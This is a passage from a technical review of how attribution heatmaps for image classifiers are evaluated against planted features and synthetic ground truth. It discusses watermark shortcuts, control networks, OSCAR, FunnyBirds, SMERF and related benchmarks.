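- a vertical stripe with shifted colours
- a vertical stripe of random pixels
- a watermark reading "IMG" and four digits, at a random position within a rectangle

Only images with the positive label were altered. The network can therefore recognise a negative image by the missing watermark, and a heatmap that highlights the empty corner where the watermark would be may be correct. To allow for this, the reference region $\phi$ includes every pixel that any of the alterations could have changed, even if the image was not altered.

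With $r = 0.5$, a correct heatmap should have nearly all its heat inside $\phi$, whatever the region's size. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of heat inside $\phi$ as in the energy-based pointing game, but with absolute values.

### How five methods did

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached a test accuracy above 95%. They tested the gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP on these networks. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added.

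No method consistently came close to 1. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its heat on regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the clue.

They also tracked the networks during training. As a network's accuracy rises above chance, it must be relying more on the planted feature, but only SHAP's heat on watermarks rose consistently with accuracy. SHAP also gave more heat to watermarks in larger type, but auditors need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

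If $r$ is above 0.5, the network can use both the bird and the alteration, so there is no single correct share. Zhou and colleagues derived a lower limit from Shapley values. Take a network with nearly perfect accuracy. Its accuracy is 0.5 if it knows nothing about the image, 1 if it knows the planted feature, and some value $a_O \le r$ if it knows only the rest of the photograph. Averaging each part's contribution over both orders gives

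$$v_{\text{planted}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - a_O)\big], \qquad v_{\text{rest}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_O - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big]$$

The two values add up to ½, so the planted feature's share is $1.5 - a_O$, which is at least $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.8$, the planted feature should receive at least 70% of the heat. SHAP's heat on watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose, which fits this account, but its heat on the other alterations did not, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

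Requiring a share near 1 is probably too strict for some of the alterations. Looking at the edges of a photograph can help to tell whether someone has dimmed its centre, because a dark centre suggests dimming in a sunny scene but not at dusk. The edges have no association with the label, but they help the network to interpret the centre, which makes them suppressors. A heatmap that highlights them may be faithful and still score lower. The requirement suits watermarks better, since text is recognisable without the rest of the photograph.

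### Why a hit needs a control network

Suppose a method highlights the watermark in 90% of networks that rely on it. That sounds impressive, but it means little if the method also highlights the watermark in 80% of networks that ignore it. If half of all networks rely on the watermark, the probability that a particular one does, given that its heatmap highlights the watermark, is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

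The heatmap raises the probability that the network uses the watermark from 50% to 53%. If the method highlighted the watermark in only 10% of the networks that ignore it, the same heatmap would raise the probability to 90%. Testing networks trained to use the planted feature gives the rate at which the method highlights the feature when it is used. Measuring the rate when the feature is ignored requires a control, a network that sees the same test images but does not use the feature.

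In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of network on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

They tested directly whether the networks had learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the planted signal and that a network had assigned to another class, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried it in training. They counted the network as relying on the signal if predictions switched more than 85% of the time. A normal network had to stay below 10% for all three signals and every class.

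If a network relies on the tag, the ideal heatmap marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared real heatmaps with this ideal using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. All the test images in this table contain the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
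| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation has the highest scores on the networks that rely on the tag, but also on the normal networks, where a heatmap that resembles the ideal is a false alarm. Testing only the networks that rely on the tag would therefore make it look like the best method. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps were closer to the ideal for "only the tag matters" when the network ignored the tag than when it used it.

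SSIM may exaggerate the false alarms. The ideal heatmap is empty except for the tag, so a heatmap with large empty areas can score well without highlighting the tag much. The share of heat on the tag would be a better measure. SSIM also inflates the scores of networks that do rely on the tag, so those scores still need to be compared with the control.

### Objects pasted on scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images of every combination, so the object gives no clue to the scene. To obtain a control, they trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

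Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey raised the object network's accuracy to 93.1% and reduced the scene network's to 9.8%.

The model contrast score is the average heat on the object in the object network minus the average heat on it in the scene network:

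$$\text{MCS} = G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{object network}}) - G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{scene network}})$$

A method scores zero if it highlights the dog in both networks or highlights nothing in either. Grad-CAM scored highest among the heatmap methods.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful the planted object was. They trained ten scene networks, the first with a dog in every picture of one scene class, the second with dogs in two classes, and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog closely tracked this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed and still outlined the dog.

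Another of their tests needs no special training. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed any of the network's class scores, although it still looked like a dog. A method passes on an image if adding the dog changes the average heat in that region by less than 10%. All the methods except the gradient and Grad-CAM failed on more than 80% of the images. Yang and Kim blame multiplying attribution scores by the input, because a conspicuous patch can then affect the heatmap through its colours alone. Integrated Gradients also uses a form of this multiplication.

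That verdict may be too harsh on Integrated Gradients, because Yang and Kim kept only positive scores. Some pixels of the dog may raise a class score while others lower it by the same amount. Integrated Gradients would correctly give these pixels positive and negative scores that cancel, but discarding the negative ones would leave a positive total and produce a false alarm.

Zhou and colleagues raise two other objections to BAM. Grey backgrounds are unlike anything in the training set, so the scene network might have failed on them partly for that reason and not only because the scene was missing. A pasted dog also leaves a dog-shaped hole in the scene, so the pixels around it contain information about the dog, and a heatmap that highlights them is not necessarily wrong.

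### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In the best-known success story involving an artefact that resembles a planted feature, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark when applied to a classifier of horses and cars. The watermark was more common in one class, and many readers took the heatmap as proof that LRP can expose shortcuts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation in *Feature salience*, using the controls that the original demonstration lacked.

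The researchers used 4,800 photographs of cats, 4,800 of dogs, and a light, translucent watermark with a logo and text. In the confounded training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each. The third set had no watermarks. They trained small CNNs on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random initialisations.

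They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen dog photo a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat photo. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced images | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
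| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The confounded network's score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, so it had learned to rely on the watermark. The balanced network did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for all the networks. They took absolute values, averaged the colour channels, and calculated the relative importance of the watermark area $W$. With $a_i$ for the resulting score of pixel $i$ and $D$ for the number of pixels in the image,

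$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

An RIW of 2 means a watermark pixel gets twice as much heat as the average pixel. The next table gives the mean RIW for cat photographs with the watermark. Deconvolution is a forerunner of guided backpropagation, Gradient SHAP is a gradient-based version of SHAP, and LRP-αβ is an LRP rule that weights positive and negative contributions differently.

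| Method | Confounded network | Balanced network | Network trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

The values for the same photographs without the watermark were between 0.99 and 1.24. Every method therefore highlighted the watermark in every network, including those for which the watermark had never been predictive.

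Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or noise in training explained only 2% to 3%. The confounded network's values were reliably higher, but the difference was too small for an auditor looking at one network's heatmaps to use.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the photograph. Their comparison with a Laplace filter supports this. The filter detects edges without a network, by adding up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracting four times the pixel itself. Its RIW on watermarked cats was 1.79, about the same as Integrated Gradients scored on the balanced network.

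In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had small numbers and dark pixels large ones, and trained new networks. The networks classified about as well as before, and the edge filter's output did not change. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now reduced the heat in its area instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced networks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ continued to behave like the edge filter.

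This reversal is expected from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. A light watermark is far from zero in the usual encoding but close to zero in the reversed one. For such methods, the number that encodes a colour seems to matter more than edges do. A second study, which used photographs of animals and vehicles, also suggests this. Brightening a whole image raised the heat on its lightness channel in every network, for all the methods except Deconvolution.

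### Two checks on the salience conclusion

Absolute values could be hiding a difference between the networks. In the confounded network, the watermark should push the score towards "dog". In the balanced network, the watermark doesn't help predict the class, so the effects of the watermark's pixels should roughly cancel. Absolute values hide this cancellation, as in the earlier example of the bird's wing, so the two networks could get the same RIW.

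Clark and colleagues used absolute values to measure importance regardless of class, and they report no signed scores. This is a serious gap for Integrated Gradients, because the signed sum over the watermark is the part of the method with a clear meaning. Their result therefore applies to heatmaps with the sign removed, as people often display them. It does not show that signed heatmaps fail to separate the confounded network from the balanced one.

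The network trained without watermarks is also a poor control, since the watermark affected its outputs. Its AUROC fell from 0.898 on clean images to 0.871 on balanced ones and 0.847 on confounded ones. The second fall suggests that the watermark pushed its outputs towards "cat", which would lower AUROC more in the confounded set because most watermarks there are on dogs. The differences between training runs were large enough to make this uncertain. But a network trained without watermarks has not learned to ignore them, so the high RIW of such networks may be partly correct.

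This leaves the balanced network as the best control. Its AUROC barely depended on the watermark, but its heatmaps highlighted the watermark nearly as much as the confounded network's did. This evidence is incomplete, because AUROC summarises a whole test set and can stay the same while individual outputs change. The network may also use the watermark's pixels as a suppressor, to work out what lies underneath. Clark and colleagues had every photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have measured how much each network responded to it by averaging the change in output between the two copies.

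The shortcut was also weaker than the one Zhou and colleagues planted. Clark and colleagues did not change the labels, so the confounded network could still recognise the animals, and its AUROC without any watermarks was 0.863. It relied only partly on the watermark, so a faithful heatmap would show only a moderate difference from the balanced network. Even so, a difference of 2% to 3% of the variance seems small compared with a fall in AUROC of 0.13.

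In the 2026 results, LRP and Gradient SHAP gave the same kind of false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 for other gradient-based methods. Neither paper tested Grad-CAM, which did well in BAM's comparison of networks.

### Comparing region rankings across networks

If the photograph itself accounts for much of a heatmap, one remedy is to subtract what different networks' heatmaps have in common. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called OSCAR in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They control how strongly an attribute such as gender is associated with the label by choosing the training photographs, not by planting a pattern.

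OSCAR uses three networks. The test network is the one suspected of relying on the attribute. The baseline network learns the same task from data in which the attribute is roughly balanced, and the attribute network learns to predict the attribute. For every test image, OSCAR divides each network's heatmap into regions and ranks them by their average heat. It then takes each region's median rank over all images to produce one ranking per network.

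It then asks whether the test network's ranking resembles the attribute network's in ways that the baseline does not explain. A linear regression predicts the test ranking $R^{T}$ from the baseline ranking $R^{B}$ and leaves residuals $e^{T}$, and a second regression does the same for the attribute ranking $R^{A}$. The partial correlation is the correlation of the two sets of residuals:

$$\rho_{TA \cdot B} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{T}, e^{A})$$

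In one experiment, the test network learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 CelebA images, which included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. With Grad-CAM heatmaps from a ResNet-50, the partial correlation was 0.96 or 0.97, depending on how Achara and colleagues divided the images. It was 0.90 to 0.92 for a network that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, trained on data in which the diagnosis was associated with sex, and 0.89 for a network that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

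High correlations alone would prove little, for the same reason that hits on a watermark prove little. Achara and colleagues therefore added more of the rare combinations to the training data, until these made up as much as 40% of it. The partial correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays. The plain correlation between the test and attribute networks changed less, and hardly at all for X-rays, so an auditor without the baseline network would have missed the difference.

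They also found that a simple classifier could identify gender from the internal activations of the balanced network almost as well as from those of the biased one. The network can therefore encode gender without relying on it for its predictions.

These results do not contradict those of Clark and colleagues. Salient structures that attract heat in all three networks raise the rank of the same regions in all three, and the regression removes much of that effect. OSCAR also averages over 1,000 images in the face and X-ray experiments, which can reveal a difference too small to see in a single heatmap. Its main experiments used Grad-CAM, so the better results may also come from the choice of explanation method.

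One experiment by Achara and colleagues provides evidence that doesn't depend on the heatmaps being right. They reduced the contribution of regions the test network shared with the attribute network to its final prediction, and increased the contribution of those it shared with the baseline. For the ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they applied the same adjustments elsewhere in the image, it averaged 21.1%, so the regions OSCAR had picked out did affect the outputs. On X-rays, the gain was small with one network (25.9% to 30.3%), and accuracy fell slightly with another.

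OSCAR requires each region to show the same thing in every image, which works for cropped faces and aligned scans but not for birds in arbitrary poses. It also needs labels for the attribute and enough images to train a balanced network, and an auditor must already suspect the attribute.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most of these tests, the evaluator knows where to look for the planted feature. But a hospital engineer who receives a trained network may not know that some X-rays contain a tag, or may inspect only X-rays without one, in which case no heatmap can highlight the tag.

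Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the heatmaps of networks that rely on the tag with those of normal networks, using only images without tags. For guided backpropagation on hand X-rays, the two sets of heatmaps looked much alike, with an SSIM of 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their scale.

The low scores mean that the heatmaps differed, but the engineer can't use this as a warning because she has only one network and doesn't know what a normal network's heatmaps would look like. Heatmaps from two normal networks trained separately might also differ this much, and the published results do not include that comparison. The methods had more trouble revealing the blurred background, even when the evaluators knew about it.

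Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The SmoothGrad median stayed at 3 when participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only median below 3 was 2, from warned participants who used TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can test for a tag only if the user thinks to look for one.

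*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, but argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting the shortcut when it is unknown.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before anyone relies on its heatmaps. Developers should first train a network that must use a known artefact and check that the method highlights it. They should then train a second network on data in which the same artefact appears at random, confirm that adding it barely changes the outputs, and check that the method does not highlight it. Passing both checks is some reason to trust the method for artefacts of that kind, but a method that detects watermarks may still miss a blurred background.

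## Tests on computer-generated images

Experimenters who plant a watermark in a photograph control only that one feature. If they generate the image with rendering software instead, they control everything in it. The software can draw the same bird without its beak and fill in whatever was behind the beak, so the removal leaves no grey patch or beak-shaped hole. It can also output the exact pixels that each part covers, so experimenters don't have to draw masks by hand.

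The experimenters also choose which feature separates the classes, so they know what information a successful classifier must use. They do not necessarily know which part of the image the network uses to get it, because the same information may appear in several places.

### A plant with one changing part

Oramas and colleagues, who developed VEBI, released an early dataset of this kind, called an8Flower. They took a ready-made 3D model of a plant, gave it a different feature for each class and rendered it from 40 angles. They then cropped and slightly rotated these renderings to produce 1,000 images per class. In one version, six classes differ only in the colour of the flower. Another version adds six classes with the same colours on the stem.

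Each image's mask covers the region that distinguishes its class. Oramas and colleagues trained a small CNN on each of these two versions, binarized the heatmaps at several thresholds and computed their IoU with the masks. They report that VEBI had a higher mean IoU than the existing methods they tested but, unlike the others, needs an additional training step.

This reference suits VEBI particularly well because VEBI selects filters that predict the true labels, and the masks show the region that determines those labels.

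In another version, one class has balls on the flower and the other has thorns on the stem. As with the missing watermarks, a network could recognise a thorny plant by its lack of balls. A faithful heatmap might then highlight the bare flower, which lies outside a mask of the thorns.

### Birds assembled from parts

The FunnyBirds dataset allows a more direct test. Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which can form 2,592 different birds. They picked 50 of these combinations at random as species and attached the parts to the same neutral body. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary at random. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

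Hesse and colleagues removed up to five randomly chosen parts from each bird in half of the training set, so that the networks would learn to classify incomplete birds. When the remaining parts fit several species, all of those species count as correct, with equal probability. Removing parts at random also discourages a network from depending on any single part. With all five parts removed, classification was no better than chance, which confirmed that the background contains no information about the species.

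### A worked part deletion

Suppose a network gives a complete bird a score of 10 for its species. The evaluator renders the bird five more times, each time without one part, and records the new score. The last column shows how much of a heatmap's heat falls on each part.

| Part removed | New score | Drop | Heat on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4.0 | 6.0 | 30% |
| Wings | 7.0 | 3.0 | 40% |
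| Tail | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Feet | 9.0 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Eyes | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10% |

The drops are the reference. They order the parts as beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes, whereas the heatmap orders them as wings, beak, feet, eyes and tail. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 8, and Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.6$$

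The single deletion score, which Hesse and colleagues use as their measure of correctness, rescales the correlation to lie between 0 and 1 and averages it over the $N$ test images:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

This heatmap scores 0.8. A random one would average 0.5.

Completeness combines four checks on the parts that an explanation marks as important. If the cut-off is 12% of the heat, these parts are the wings, beak and feet in this example.

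- **Preservation:** the evaluator removes the tail and the eyes, and the predicted species should stay the same.
- **Deletion:** the evaluator removes the wings, beak and feet, and the prediction should change.
- **Sufficient parts:** some combinations of parts are enough to identify the species. The score is the share of such a combination that the explanation includes, using whichever combination overlaps most with it. If the beak and tail suffice, the heatmap gets 0.5 because it includes only the beak. If the wings and feet also suffice, it gets 1.
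- **Distractibility:** a part or background object counts as unimportant if removing it lowers the score by less than 5%, which here applies to the eyes. The explanation loses marks for including unimportant items, and this heatmap correctly leaves out the eyes.

Hesse and colleagues average the first three scores, then average the result with the distractibility score. Without the distractibility score, a heatmap that highlighted the whole bird would score very well.

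Contrastivity measures whether heatmaps depend on the class. The evaluator picks two other species that each share two parts with the pictured bird, for example one with its beak and tail and one with its wings and feet. The beak and tail should receive more heat in the heatmap for the species that has them than in the heatmap for the other species, and likewise for the wings and feet. Hesse and colleagues use only images where removing the parts confirms that the network's scores depend on them in this way. The chance level is again 0.5.

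### What the birds revealed

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and method, and the table lists ten of them. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small image patches, and Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient.

| Network and method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, its own heatmap | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
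| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16, Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| VGG16, Input×Gradient | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, Input×Gradient | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
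| ProtoPNet on ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet probably ranked first because it processes patches almost independently, so a heatmap leaves out little of how it decides. Among methods that work on any of the tested networks, Integrated Gradients had the best average score. Grad-CAM matched it on VGG16 but fell from 0.86 there to 0.69 on ResNet-50. RISE scored higher than Input×Gradient on VGG16 but lower on ResNet-50. A ranking of methods on one network may therefore not hold for another, even on the same images.

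Correctness was the weakest dimension overall. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, RISE and Input×Gradient scored between 0.54 and 0.56, hardly better than random. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the methods fail to convey relative importance or a heatmap is too simple to describe the network.

The correctness score may be part of the problem, because rank correlation gives small differences as much weight as large ones. Suppose a network relies almost entirely on the beak, and removing any other part changes its output by a few hundredths. A heatmap that ranks the beak first but orders the other four parts at random has an expected correlation of 0.5, or a correctness of 0.75. The highest correctness in the study was 0.79, for RISE on a vision transformer. Some of the apparent failures may be errors in ordering parts that barely mattered. Correlating each part's heat with the drop in output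 when that part is removed would show how much this contributes.

ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.5, which means ProtoPNet tended to rank parts in the wrong order. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of the image patches that ProtoPNet matched to its prototypes. Only 51% touched the same part of the bird as the prototype, 26.3% touched no part at all, and 18.5% contained four or five parts. When a patch covers most of the bird, the score probably reflects the sizes of the parts more than their importance.

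### Networks trained to follow a known rule

Real classifiers may combine several features, for instance by using one object only when another is present. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark for testing explanation methods on classifiers like these. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has a black background with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of these can be missing, which gives 12 combinations.

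Kim and colleagues labelled these combinations according to seven rules and trained CNNs on each. Under one simple rule, the label depends only on the large box, and under the other, only on the letter. One complex rule gives a positive label only if both boxes are present. The other four are conditional, such as a rule where the small box determines the label if the large box is present and the letter determines it otherwise.

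They then tested each network on new images of every combination. Accuracy was 100% in every case for the simple rules and at least 90% for the complex ones. Because some combinations differ in only one object, these results show which changes alter the prediction. If the large box stays in place and the network answers correctly with an A, a B or no letter, the letter does not affect its answer in those images.

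For each heatmap, Kim and colleagues measured the shares of heat on objects that were relevant and irrelevant under the rule. They counted a method as successful if more than half the heat fell on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Even the better methods became less accurate when an irrelevant object appeared, although the rule had not changed.

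The methods performed much worse on the complex rules. Only one variant of LRP succeeded on every combination, and only for the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted almost every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from its heatmaps.

Under the conditional rule above, the methods failed worst when the image contained the large box and the letter B but no small box. The network should ignore the letter in this case, but most methods highlighted it more than the box. Of 15 methods and variants, 13 had their lowest score on this combination. Kim and colleagues found the same decline from simple to complex rules with AlexNet, VGG16, and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to their input.

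SMERF shows that a method may find the right object when the network relies on that object alone and still fail when the network combines several. Tests with a single planted watermark could not show this.

### Selecting an object with a question

In an ordinary classification image, the main object is usually the relevant one. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, changed which object is relevant by asking networks different questions about the same image. Each image shows 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a grey surface. The heatmap should highlight the small cube when the question is about the cube's colour, and the sphere when the question is about the sphere, so a method that always highlights the most conspicuous object cannot do well.

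The dataset has 10,000 images with 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that involve comparing, counting or locating objects. Arras and colleagues placed many objects close together or partly behind one another, so that a network could not easily recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

These tests assume that the object a question is about contains the relevant information, because the background is uniform. But to answer a question about "the small cube", a network may also need to examine the other objects to rule them out. Heat on a large cube nearby could be a correct part of the explanation, although scoring against the mask for a simple question would count it as an error.

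### Backgrounds that help cancel noise

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) controls the relation between the background and the object. Its networks distinguish a T from an L, each made of four square blocks, in 64-by-64-pixel images. The background is random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph.

Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use a pixel just outside the T to estimate the noise under the T and recover the shape more clearly. That pixel is a suppressor because it helps the network but has no association with the label. In unsmoothed noise, neighbouring pixels are independent, so the network can't use them this way.

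Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on three types of network, including a CNN. The methods often did no better than random heatmaps or edge filters, and gave high scores to features unrelated to the label. Heatmaps could also differ greatly between types of network on the same data.

Those errors do not necessarily make the heatmaps unfaithful. The reference includes only pixels associated with the label, so it excludes suppressors even when the network relies on them. XAI-TRIS therefore tests whether a heatmap identifies informative features, and a method can fail because it correctly highlights suppressors that the network relies on.

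One of the tasks is designed to force a network to use several regions. Every image contains both letters, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. Either letter alone predicts the class no better than chance, so a network with high accuracy must use both.

### Shapes on textures and crowded drawings

Changing the background can also change which method appears best. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) placed the same kinds of shapes on stripes, on one wood texture and on 5,640 different textures. They compared thirteen methods by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move a heatmap's values until they match the reference.

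Guided backpropagation ranked first on all three backgrounds, tying with LRP on the wood. Its distances were 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for Grad-CAM. RISE ranked last on the stripes (0.91) and the wood (0.82), but its distance fell to 0.30 on the varied textures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many backgrounds learns to ignore them and is therefore less affected when RISE covers part of the image.

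Guided backpropagation came first here but did poorly in SMERF. One likely reason is that SMERF includes irrelevant objects. If all the shapes in an image count towards the label, a method that outlines every shape can score well without distinguishing between them. Earth mover's distance also adds only a small penalty for heat just outside an object, because the heat has to move only a few pixels.

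Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues created a benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) by placing small circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class has the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the researchers infer that the networks rely on the shapes.

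They mainly wanted to find a good score for use when there is no ground truth. They computed heatmaps with five CAM methods and five others, measured each heatmap's cosine similarity to the mask, and checked which scores agreed best with that similarity. Their own score, ARCC, agreed best. It rewards heatmaps that are compact, change little when recomputed on an image masked by the heatmap, and do well on a pixel-removal test called ROAD.

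The small shapes may have favoured ARCC. If a shape fills 1% of an image and a heatmap evenly highlights a block four times that size around it, the cosine similarity between the shape and the heatmap is only 0.5. Compact heatmaps therefore have an advantage, and compactness is one component of ARCC. When Domeniconi and colleagues repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, ARCC did about as well as ROAD on its own.

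CAM heatmaps from early layers are detailed but noisy, while those from late layers are cleaner but coarse. RefineCAM multiplies the heatmap from an early layer by those from later layers, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. Domeniconi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On the three CNNs, it raised ARCC in 12 of 15 cases, for example from 0.37 to 0.51 for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18. On a transformer, it lowered ARCC for four of the five methods.

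These gains are weaker evidence than a comparison with masks. Multiplying heatmaps across layers makes the result more compact. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.5 in each of four layers ends up at about 0.06 before rescaling. This alone may account for some of the improvement in ARCC, whether or not RefineCAM highlights the right pixels.

### Verified or inferred

The benchmarks differ in how they connect the reference to the trained network.

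| Benchmark | Reference | Evidence that the network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| an8Flower | the part that defines the class | inferred from how the classes differ |
| CLEVR-XAI | the objects the question concerns | inferred from the question and the plain background |
| XAI-TRIS | pixels associated with the label | inferred from the data and from accuracy of at least 80% |
| Shapes on textures | the shapes that determine the label | inferred from the data and near-perfect accuracy |
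| Shapes on crowded drawings | the shape | inferred from the data and about 99% accuracy |
| SMERF | the objects named in the rule | outputs checked for every labelled combination of objects |
| FunnyBirds | parts whose removal changes the output | measured for each test image |

The sufficient-parts check in FunnyBirds infers what the network must use from how the species differ, rather than measuring it. On its own, this check would give full marks to a heatmap that highlights a sufficient combination of parts other than the one the network uses. The preservation and deletion checks can catch this mistake because they run the network.

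High accuracy shows which feature a network relies on if only one feature could have produced that accuracy. On the crowded drawings, the background is uninformative, so a network with 99% accuracy must be using the shape in some way. But it might identify a triangle from a single corner, in which case the mask of the whole shape includes parts the network doesn't use.

### When two cues contain the same information

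Suppose a species has both a hooked beak and blue wings, and no other species has either. The next table shows four networks that all recognise complete birds of this species perfectly but differ in how they use the beak and wings.

| The network uses | Complete bird | Beak removed | Wings removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the beak | recognised | missed | recognised | missed |
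| only the wings | recognised | recognised | missed | missed |
| either one | recognised | recognised | recognised | missed |
| both together | recognised | missed | missed | missed |

Accuracy on complete birds cannot distinguish these networks. A mask covering both parts would be wrong for the first two networks. For example, if a network uses only the beak, a heatmap confined to the wings is completely wrong, even though all its heat lies inside the mask.

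Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only some of the informative pixels. One of their measures, importance mass accuracy, has the same formula as the energy-based pointing game, so a faithful heatmap confined to the beak gets the maximum score of 1, but so does the misleading wing heatmap.

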